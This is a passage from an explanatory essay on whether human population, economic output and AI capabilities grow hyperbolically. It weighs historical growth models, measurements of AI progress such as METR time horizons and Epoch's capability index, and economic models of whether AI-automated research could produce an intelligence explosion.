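The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by size. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities, farming and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians did the same, but without boomerangs, spear-throwers or stone tools with handles, and they had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* calls Tasmania's isolation the longest known in human history. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that if size did not matter, the chance of the five regions falling in this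 order would be 1 in 120.

This is the most persuasive evidence for the model, but five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. The Old World also had most of the animals that people could tame and most of the grains that were easiest to farm, and either advantage could have produced the same ranking. Larger regions are more likely to contain such species, so Kremer's test cannot separate the effect of more inventors from the effect of more useful plants and animals.

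Kremer's model matches the order of the regions' population densities better than the densities themselves. For the model to reach the Old World's actual density by 1500, he had to make the effect of population on growth about six times as strong as in his calculations for the whole world. Even then, the model gave the Americas about 0.06 people per square kilometre, a sixth of the estimate in the table. He suggested several possible reasons, including errors in the early population figures and differences in land quality.

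### A smooth curve or a few jumps

The growth rate may instead have risen in steps. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson described two million years of world output as a series of eras, each with a roughly constant growth rate. In the era of hunting, output took more than 200,000 years to double. Farming reduced the doubling time to about 900 years, and industry eventually reduced it to about 15 years or less. In his account, nearly all the acceleration took place in the transitions between eras.

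Hanson noted that each era had grown around a hundred times faster than the one before. If another transition followed the same pattern, the world economy might begin to double in days. He thought the timing of earlier transitions weakly suggested that this could happen within a century. The evidence is weak because it rests on only two transitions. On a hyperbola, growth rates rise for generations before they become extreme, but in Hanson's account growth can be steady until shortly before a jump, so steady growth today isn't evidence for or against one.

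In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, added randomness to the smooth curve. In his model, growth still tends to rise with the size of the economy, but random shocks push output up or down at every moment. A shock has lasting effects because an economy shrunk by a plague, for example, grows more slowly afterwards. Roodman fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Because the shocks are random, he got a range of dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047.

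The model predicted the last two centuries poorly. Roodman fitted it to the data up to a given date and compared its forecast with what happened next. Growth in the industrial era was repeatedly near or above the top of the model's likely range, and growth since about 1970 has been slower than forecast. If the shocks were independent, as the model assumes, high and low surprises would be mixed together. Long runs in one direction suggest that something else changed, first to speed growth up and later to slow it down. Roodman took the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run and could explode or collapse, not as a literal forecast.

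Ben Garfinkel questioned the data in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Figures for ancient population are partly guesses, and figures for ancient output are less reliable still, because scholars often calculate them by multiplying a guess about population by an assumption about income. When growth is slow, small errors in these figures can greatly change the estimated growth rate. Kremer's table has 170 million people in the year 1 and 190 million in the year 200, or growth of about 0.056% a year. If the true number in the year 1 was 187 million, 10% higher, growth was about 0.008% a year, roughly one-seventh as fast. Garfinkel concluded that the data cannot show that growth rose steadily between the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution, and that a single break at the Industrial Revolution fits about as well.

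Kremer anticipated part of this objection. He argued that random errors in the estimates should hide a link between population and growth, not create one, and he found similar results with three other sets of population figures. But the compilers all faced the same gaps in the evidence and may have filled them in similar ways, so the agreement between their figures is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be.

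In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko (2025) plotted one divided by population, using current population estimates. If population follows C/(T − t), this quantity is (T − t)/C, which falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the date T. The plot is straight only after about 1700. From 10,000 BC to 3000 BC, population grew roughly exponentially, taking nearly three thousand years to triple, and growth then sped up gradually. Around 1700 the number of people added each year rose about fourfold. Extending the line from 1700 to 2000 gives an infinite population in 2030, close to von Foerster's date.

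Kremer's figures lead to a similar conclusion. If population growth were truly hyperbolic, the annual growth rate per billion people would be constant. Calculated from his table, it was about 2.4% between 10,000 BC and the year 1, only 0.25% from then until 1600, and 0.42% from 1600 to 1960. Population growth did rise over the whole record, but much less regularly than either Kremer's simple model or von Foerster's formula requires. Von Foerster's formula also fails when run backwards, since it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

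Economic data put the break at about the same time. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, estimates that world output rose about 700-fold in two thousand years, mostly since 1700, and a statistical test also dates the start of the rapid rise to 1700. This is only limited confirmation, because early output figures depend heavily on population figures. The test was also designed for random samples, but output in one year is closely related to output in the next.

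Yakovenko attributes the break to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, partly because population and carbon dioxide in the air rose together from 1700 to 2000. But almost any two quantities that grew quickly over those centuries would show the same pattern, and in 1700 very few people outside Britain relied on coal. Maize and potatoes from the Americas were also spreading through Europe and Asia then, and could feed more people on the same land.

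None of this casts doubt on the rise in growth. By Kremer's figures, population grew about 0.04% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1 and 2% a year in the 1960s, some fifty times faster. If the true population in 10,000 BC was ten times his estimate, or a tenth of it, the early growth rate would have been about 0.01% or 0.06%, respectively, still tiny by comparison. The long record therefore shows a very large acceleration. Whether growth rose continuously or in one or two steps is unsettled, but the case for steps is stronger for the centuries before 1700.

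Curve fitting is even less useful for predicting what comes next. Yakovenko rounds off the hyperbola to keep the population finite, so that it peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. The fall results from his choice of a formula that is symmetric around its peak. The predicted peak may already be too low, since DeGeurin's figure for 2026 is above it, though Yakovenko uses World Bank data, which run slightly lower.

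*Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model* (Zaccone and Trachenko, 2025) uses an equation that can produce exponential growth, S-curves or a "doomsday" when population becomes infinite, depending mainly on one number, K. A larger population grows faster in percentage terms when K is positive and more slowly when it is negative. Zaccone and Trachenko find that K changed from positive to negative around 1970. Had it stayed positive, population could have become infinite by 2053. With the negative value, the equation gives about 74 billion people in 2260. If the Earth could support only 2 billion people and that limit took effect today, population would halve by 2064. The equation is flexible enough to fit every past period, so it can also extrapolate to almost any future, and it doesn't explain why K changed sign.

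### Why the loop broke

Demographers explain the change around 1970 by the demographic transition, the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones. Deaths usually fall first, as medicine, sanitation and food supplies improve, and population grows rapidly because parents are still having many children. Later they have fewer, and growth slows. Around 1960 much of the world was in the fast middle stage, which is why von Foerster's curve seemed to fit so well shortly before it failed.

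Kremer's full model explains why a loop that had run for millennia might end this way. His simple version assumes that population immediately catches up with any improvement in technology, but people can only have children so fast. Once technology improved quickly enough, population could no longer keep up, and income per person began to rise. At first, richer parents had more surviving children. Beyond a certain income they had fewer, partly because higher wages made time spent raising children more expensive, and partly because education cost more and paid off better.

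Naudé follows the economist Oded Galor in treating education as the main factor. When technology changes slowly, an extra worker is worth more to a family than an educated child. When it changes quickly, education becomes more valuable, so parents have fewer children and spend more on each. In both accounts, acceleration caused the transition. This limit differs from the crowded field that limits Modis's rabbits, because human population growth slowed as people became richer, not as they ran out of food.

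The effect on technology can be large. From the historical record and modern growth rates, Kremer estimated how progress depends on the number of people and on existing technology:

dA/dt = g × p^1.2 × A^0.4

If technology doubles and population still follows it, population eventually rises eightfold when α is two-thirds, and technology then advances 16 times as fast. This corresponds to an exponent r of 4, which gives hyperbolic growth. If population instead stays constant, doubling technology raises the speed of progress by only about a third, so percentage growth falls by a third and the exponent is 0.4. On these estimates, ending the link between technology and population turns explosive growth into growth that gradually slows. The two exponents are rough, since Kremer worked them out from assumed growth rates of 2% a year for technology and 1% for population, but the conclusion holds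 for any exponent on A below 1.

Growth did not slow as abruptly as this suggests, because countries put a rising share of their people into research, as the American figures from Bloom and colleagues show. That share can keep rising for some time, especially as more people in poorer countries get the chance to do research, but it cannot rise forever.

In an essay that SSC Podcast (2019) published as audio, Scott Alexander argued that AI could restore the loop by adding researchers without requiring more births. He called the argument very speculative and credited most of the ideas to a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In the past, greater output fed more people, and some of them had new ideas that raised output further. After the demographic transition, greater output no longer led to more people. If AI systems can do research, greater output can pay for more computers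 to run them, and their discoveries can raise output again.

On Kremer's estimates, the new loop could make growth hyperbolic again even if it were weaker than the old one. If the number of AI researchers doubled whenever technology doubled, and they did all the research, each doubling of technology would triple the speed of progress. The exponent would be 1.6, which is below the old value of 4 but above the 1 needed for hyperbolic growth. This calculation assumes that AI researchers are as useful as the people they replace and that nothing else holds research back, and neither assumption can be tested against the history of population. It also leaves out the loop's speed. A child takes about twenty years to become a researcher, while a company can start another copy of an AI system as soon as it has a computer to run it on.

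## Is progress in AI itself speeding up?

AI can improve very fast without its progress speeding up. If the length of the longest job that an AI system can do doubles every seven months, the gains are dramatic, but the growth is exponential at a constant rate. Progress would be accelerating if the doubling time shrank, for example from seven months to five and then to three and a half. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth is a straight line, and accelerating growth curves upwards.

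To show that AI progress has sped up, researchers need comparable test results from several years, with enough models in each period to estimate separate growth rates. The difference between the rates has to be larger than the margin of error, and the tests have to be hard enough that the best models still fail some of them. Few measures of AI meet these conditions for long.

### METR's time horizons

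METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model succeeds at half the time.

To find a model's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and times those who succeed. It runs the model six times on every task and fits a curve that gives its chance of success at each task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours on the original tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of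 roughly that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR first reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives new estimates from a larger set of 228 tasks. The table also shows the yearly growth that each doubling time implies.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
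|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | about 17-fold |

A shrinking doubling time is a sign of acceleration. Because the periods overlap, the first figure includes the fast recent years, so growth before 2023 was probably slower than that figure indicates.

The size of the speed-up depends on which tasks METR uses, however. On its earlier set of 170 tasks, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. On the new set, the measured horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, although neither model had changed. The doubling time shrank on both sets, so the new tasks made the speed-up look larger but did not create it.

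The data are thinnest for the longest tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and that the original set had only 14 tasks in that range. The new set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR timed people on just five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and the margin of error for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the horizon of the model's predecessor, released ten weeks earlier, at about 4.9 hours. The true gain could therefore have been anywhere from almost nothing to more than thirteenfold.

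METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It last added a model on 8 May 2026, and Metavert found no later update when it checked on 6 October. The series therefore can't show whether the doubling time has kept shrinking since the spring of 2026. METR found that an exponential curve fits much better than a hyperbola, but it used models released up to March 2025, before most of the faster growth.

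### Scores that run into 100%

Most AI tests have a stricter limit than METR's, because no model can score above 100%. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all of it, but the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). With a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, it scored 100%.

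This is extremely fast progress, but it does not show acceleration. Suppose a model scores 1% in March and its odds of solving a puzzle double every month. Its score would be 2% in April, 14% in July, 39% in September and 72% in November, close to the real result. The monthly gain would grow from one percentage point to 17 in October, then shrink to about 7 by January. Someone who watched only the score would think progress had sped up sharply and then slowed, even though the odds doubled every month.

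The designers of a new benchmark also partly choose where its scores start. They usually pick tasks that current models fail, so scores start near zero and have plenty of room to rise.

### Epoch AI's capability index

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. This reduces the problem of benchmark ceilings, because harder tests can separate models that all do well on easier ones. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

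Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a change of pace in the index and three other measures: METR's time horizons, a set of mathematics benchmarks, and a programming benchmark called WeirdML. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early data and checked how well each curve predicted the results of models from the next six months. It then added one more model to the data and repeated the test. This is stricter than fitting all the data at once, because a flexible curve can match the past closely and still predict badly.

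Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves predicted nearly as well, so the test doesn't establish the exact shape of the growth.

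WeirdML showed no speed-up. It gives models only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on training for these conditions. Also, only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, which is too little to detect a modest change. The measures that did show a speed-up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on them automatically. Progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere.

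Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for ordinary models. Epoch's older analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found smaller changes, with growth becoming 90% faster on the index in April 2024 and 40% faster on METR's horizons that October. Epoch's estimates all show that progress sped up in 2024, but the size of the increase ranges from 40% to about threefold.

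### The supply of computing power

AI developers also need chips, and the supply of computing power has not accelerated. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chips after the release of ChatGPT. Growth shows signs of slowing further since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before the next generation of chips.

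A single quarter can give a very different impression. Epoch AI also found that the computing power of the AI chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. At that pace it would grow 16-fold in a year, but Broadcom is only one supplier, and it was switching to a more powerful chip.

Growth in the supply of chips slowed at about the time that AI capabilities began to improve faster, so chip supply is unlikely to explain all of the speedup. But chips take time to install, and the 2023 surge in supply may have helped developers train the reasoning models of 2024. Companies also use many of their chips to serve customers, so total supply is only a rough guide to the computing power used to develop the best models.

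### Steady on one scale, explosive on another

When a chess program's Elo rating rises steadily, its odds of winning grow exponentially, because every 400 points multiply the odds by ten. A program that gains 50 points a year has ten times its original odds after eight years and a hundred times after sixteen.

Other changes of scale have stronger effects. Suppose an AI system gets 50% of its tasks right, and that share then rises by ten percentage points a year. The table converts these results into the average number of tasks per mistake.

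| Year | Correct answers | Tasks per mistake | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | |
| 1 | 60% | 2.5 | 25% |
| 2 | 70% | 3.3 | 33% |
| 3 | 80% | 5 | 50% |
| 4 | 90% | 10 | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | no finite value | |

The second column is a straight line. The third is 10/(5 − t), where t is the year, a hyperbola that goes to infinity in year 5. A forecaster who saw only the third column would find growth rates rising towards infinity, although the system merely stops making mistakes in year 5.

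Ord notes that METR's time horizon behaves in a similar way. If a system has a fixed 10% chance of ruining its work in each hour, its 50% horizon is about 6.6 hours. At 5% the horizon is 13.5 hours, and at 1% it is 69 hours. Going from 1% to zero makes the horizon infinite, although it removes only one failure per hundred hours. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR uses, but it could still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

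Ord concludes that whether growth is faster than exponential depends on the scale used to measure it, but whether it reaches infinity at a finite date is the same on a wide range of scales. Taking logarithms can turn an exponential curve into a straight line, but it cannot remove a finite-time singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity. A scale with a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct answers, can remove the singularity.

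In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects to all such charts. Saying that AI is accelerating requires a scale on which each unit means the same improvement, just as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. No measure of AI has this property. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. In making scientific breakthroughs, for example, going from never succeeding to occasionally succeeding may matter more than all the later gains in reliability.

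This is a serious objection to any claim based on one chart, because a suitable change of scale can straighten any rising curve. It is less persuasive against Epoch's finding that three measures changed pace at around the same time. For scale alone to account for that, each scale would have to be stretched at just the level that models had reached in 2024. The three measures overlap in subject matter, so they aren't independent, but together they are good evidence that something changed that year. The size of the change still depends on the scale used.

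### One change of pace or several

One change of pace is not enough to support the acceleration view, which holds that progress keeps speeding up. Epoch's index shows little sign of continued acceleration so far. The best score rose by 14.8 points a year from the first reasoning models in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

These rates are sensitive to the dates chosen, because records come in jumps. Dividing the periods at October 2025 instead gives 12.8 points a year before and 18.2 after, which looks like acceleration. But no model had beaten Claude Fable 5 by 1 September 2026, and extending the second period to that date lowers its rate to 13.5. A straight line fits the data well, though a moderate speed-up or slowdown could go undetected.

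The faster pace may also be temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x year* links it to reinforcement learning, in which models practise on tasks and get rewards for success. Developers can quickly increase the share of computing power they use for this while the share is small, but they can't raise it above 100%. Once the share is large, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total spending on computing. The essay predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but scores up to June 2026 show no slowdown.

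The best evidence for a second change comes from a single company. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and published their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they used Anthropic's own version of the index and estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With other companies' models included, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

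Part of the difference between 1.9 and 1.4 may be that Anthropic was catching up. On Epoch's public scores, its best model rose about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, and about 22 points a year from then until June 2026. Its best model was three points behind GPT-5 at the start of the faster period and held the record at the end. A company can speed up by closing a gap even if the best models across the field improve at a constant pace. METR thinks that AI's help with research probably caused most of Anthropic's speed-up, which raises the separate question of whether AI progress can accelerate itself.

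A total can also accelerate when none of its parts does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Suppose one company earns 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, though each company's growth rate stays the same. The total can never grow faster than tenfold a year, so this kind of acceleration levels off.

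Higher scores on the index may not mean equal gains in useful work, either. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own office, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its index. None met the standard it expects of an employee. But a single test measures ability at one point in time and cannot show how fast it is changing.

If the trend since September 2024 continues, a model that sets a new record at the start of 2027 should score about 170 on Epoch's index, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176. Several records above that range would be much stronger evidence that the pace had changed a second time than any dividing date picked after looking at the existing data.

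## Can AI research done by AI produce runaway progress?

Even if AI's help with research caused most of Anthropic's recent speed-up, progress is runaway only if it keeps accelerating. A one-time doubling of researchers' speed would raise growth at first, but growth would gradually fall back because ideas get harder to find. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI has to speed up research by more than enough to offset this growing difficulty. Economists have a standard equation for weighing these two effects.

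### From human researchers to AI researchers

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 as part of a model of economic growth. It is an idea production function, which gives the rate of technical progress from the research effort spent and the level already reached:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

For AI, A is the quality of the software, such as how much useful work it gets out of a given stock of chips. L is the amount of research labour, δ sets the overall pace, and λ is the returns to labour. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The last constant, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

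Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ L^λ / A^β. With a fixed number of researchers and β above 0, this rate falls as the software improves. It stays constant only if the research workforce grows fast enough to keep the top of the fraction in step with the bottom:

growth rate of A = (λ / β) × growth rate of L

The fraction λ/β is the returns ratio. If it is 1.5, a research workforce that grows 20% a year sustains software growth of 30% a year.

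Now suppose that AI does all the research. The number of AI researchers depends on the stock of chips, C, and on how efficiently the software uses them, so L = C × A. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers on the same chips. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If the stock of chips is fixed, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). It rises with every improvement when λ is greater than β, that is, when the returns ratio is above 1. As in the earlier example, a ratio of 1.5 means that 20% growth in the workforce supports 30% growth in software. Because better software now acts as a larger workforce, that 30% then supports 45%, and growth keeps accelerating. With a ratio of 0.5, 20% supports 10%, then 5%, so growth keeps slowing even though AI does all the work.

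### What the estimates rest on

The ratio compares growth in software quality with growth in research effort, so researchers can estimate it from years when people still did the research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that, in the conventional model, an explosion follows if algorithms have improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown.

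Chan and colleagues use 2025 estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Averaged over the three fields, the returns to labour are 1.40 and the difficulty constant is 1.01, which makes the returns ratio about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality raises the percentage growth rate by 31%, because 2^(1.40 − 1.01) is 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace of software improvements in training.

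| Doubling of software quality | Time it takes (months) | Months since the start | Growth rate compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 2.3 times |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 3.9 times |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 6.6 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 11.4 times |

By this calculation, progress is more than ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that with the same figures the formula reaches infinity after 19 months. The formula must fail by then, less than two months after the tenfold speed-up, and it could easily fail sooner.

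The ratio is very uncertain. In one of the three fields, its 90% interval runs from 0.73 to 2.09, and in another from 0.38 to 2.71. Language models are the only field whose whole interval, 1.07 to 3.21, lies above 1. The first interval includes both slowing and accelerating progress. If the difficulty constant stays at 1.01 and the ratio is 0.73, each doubling takes 21% longer than the last. If the ratio is 2.09, each doubling takes less than half as long as the last, and the formula reaches infinity in under nine months.

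The estimate of 1.40 for λ, the returns to labour, is also suspicious. Ord says λ is usually assumed to be at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way. A value of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. Researchers may help each other that much, but it is more likely that something else was growing at the same time. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so the estimates may credit researchers with progress that came from bigger computers. If λ were 1 and the ratio still 1.39, the growth rate would take about 23 months to rise tenfold instead of 17.

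Ho and Whitfill are among the sharpest critics of such estimates, including their own. They measured research effort by counting published papers in each field, which misses ideas that came from outside that field. Language models, for example, rely on "residual connections", which pass information past some of a network's layers and owe much to work in computer vision. To measure the results of research, they had only an average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume that software improved at a constant pace. They also doubt that Jones's equation still holds when the workforce grows a thousandfold in a few years, because economists developed it for economies that grow by a few per cent a year. They would prefer experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how many improvements each team finds.

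The estimates also use the wrong kind of efficiency. They track how much computing it takes to train a model of a given ability, but the number of AIs that can do research depends on how much it takes to run one. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows whether research improves both kinds of efficiency equally. The estimates could be too low, because most leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run.

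### More researchers or better ones

In the simple model, running more AI researchers improves the software, but the researchers never become smarter. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion". He thinks it may be a lower bound on what could happen, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the model treats the number of researchers as a substitute for their talent. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides AI progress into efficiency, the amount of research a unit of computing power produces on tasks AI can already do, and capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

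In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI researchers multiply, but the tasks that people still do limit progress. With Tadepalli's values, an AI that could do half of all research tasks would raise research output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited computing power, and one that could do 90% would raise it at most about 370-fold. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce does not grow.

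Capability and efficiency each have their own returns ratio, and both ratios must be above 1 for an explosion. Tadepalli estimates a ratio of 3.45 for capability, based on METR's time horizons, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli drew values at random from these uncertainty ranges, 49% of the draws produced an explosion. Efficiency had the lower ratio in 80% of the draws.

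The 49% is a weak forecast because it depends on the chosen ranges. The simulations are more useful for showing that the rate of efficiency progress matters most. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest progress produced an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. Existing estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli's model also considers only whether AI can replace human thinking, not the computing power that researchers need for experiments and training, so an explosion might not happen even where the model predicts one.

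### The time that each round takes

All of these equations treat improvement as continuous. In practice, people or AI systems must design, train, test and deploy a better system before it can help with the next one. Ord argues that the time each round takes, called the generation time, determines whether growth can reach infinity.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined that computing speed doubles every two years, and that AI systems running on those computers take over the research that keeps it doubling. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes half a year, then a quarter, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take a total of four years.

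Growth reaches infinity in this example because the rounds get shorter, not because each adds more. Ord proves that when progress comes in rounds, it reaches infinity at a finite date only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a limited period.
- The gains from all the rounds together exceed every limit.

Doing well on one condition cannot make up for failing the other. If the first round takes two years and the nth takes 2/n years, a thousand rounds take about 15 years and a million take about 29. The total time has no limit, so there is no singularity, however large the gain from each round. If the nth round instead takes 2/n² years, all the rounds together take about 3.3 years, and growth reaches infinity within that time even if each round adds the same modest amount.

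The first condition is very hard to meet because almost any real process has a minimum duration. Suppose no round in Solomonoff's example can take less than three months.

| Years since the start | Computing speed with no minimum | Computing speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | no finite value | 32 |
| 5 | | 512 |
| 6 | | 8,192 |
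| 10 | | about 540 million |

The minimum removes the singularity, but speed still ends up growing 16-fold a year, compared with 1.4-fold at the start. Growth can even remain super-exponential if each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last. Li and colleagues studied Jones's equation with a fixed delay before each improvement takes effect. Any delay prevents growth from reaching infinity. But with a returns ratio of 1.39, the cumulative number of doublings eventually rises by about 39% over each delay period, which no real technology could sustain for long.

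Ord concludes that a feedback loop that takes time normally produces super-exponential growth without a singularity. The continuous equation dA/dt = kA^r cannot describe such growth, so economists who use it to model AI research can mistake a dangerous acceleration for a singularity.

The time AI takes to complete one round of self-improvement varies enormously with what is being improved. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but the gains soon run out if the model itself stays the same. Designing a better training run takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Ord expects each kind of round to get shorter until it reaches a minimum length.

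He finds it plausible that an explosion would then go through four phases. At first, people do the research and progress is exponential. As AI takes over, generation times fall towards machine speeds and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generation times stop falling, growth is exponential again but much faster. Finally, growth slows as the software approaches a ceiling, making the whole curve an S-curve.

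An intelligence explosion could stop well below the greatest intelligence that physics allows. Neural networks may have limits that other methods would not, and there may be too little training data on some subjects. The explosion could therefore end with systems that are far better than people at some things and still poor at others. Society could also run into trouble without an explosion. Ord points out that if AI made progress ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, ten years of advances would arrive every year.

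### Experiments and other slow steps

AI researchers also need computers for their experiments, which may be the best argument against an explosion driven by software alone. Ho and Whitfill calculated how much this could matter, using their estimate that leading companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on computing power and a third on people. If those shares reflect how much each contributes to progress, doubling the number of researchers without adding computers would raise research output by only 26%, since 2^(1/3) is 1.26. This would cut the returns ratio to a third of its value. The central estimates for the three fields would fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.63, so the feedback loop would fade.

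This calculation assumes that computing power and labour can partly replace each other, and that the shares stay the same. An explosion is even less likely if labour can't replace computing at all, and more likely if AI researchers find ways to learn more from small experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews an attempt to measure how easily one can replace the other and describes its findings as inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of its models.

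More efficient software reduces the computing power needed for a given experiment, but it also lets companies train larger models on the same computers. If experiments have to grow in step with the largest models, which Chan and colleagues consider possible, a company can run no more experiments than before.

Some improvements also work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the main stage of training have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If the supply of computing power stopped growing, some future software improvements would bring little benefit until companies had bigger computers. This affects estimates of the returns ratio, because nearly all the historical data come from years when computing power was growing fast.

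AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost falls by only half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls at the part that AI cannot yet improve.

Finally, a company can't do all its research at once. When the result of one experiment determines what to try next, a million researchers have to wait for it just as ten would. Epoch AI treats this as a reason for delay. Jones's equation has no such limit, so with enough researchers it allows any amount of progress in five minutes.

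### Feedback through the rest of the economy

The bottleneck argument is strongest when the stock of computers is fixed. Over several years the stock grows, because better AI can help engineers design chips and brings in revenue to buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in each sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for further research.

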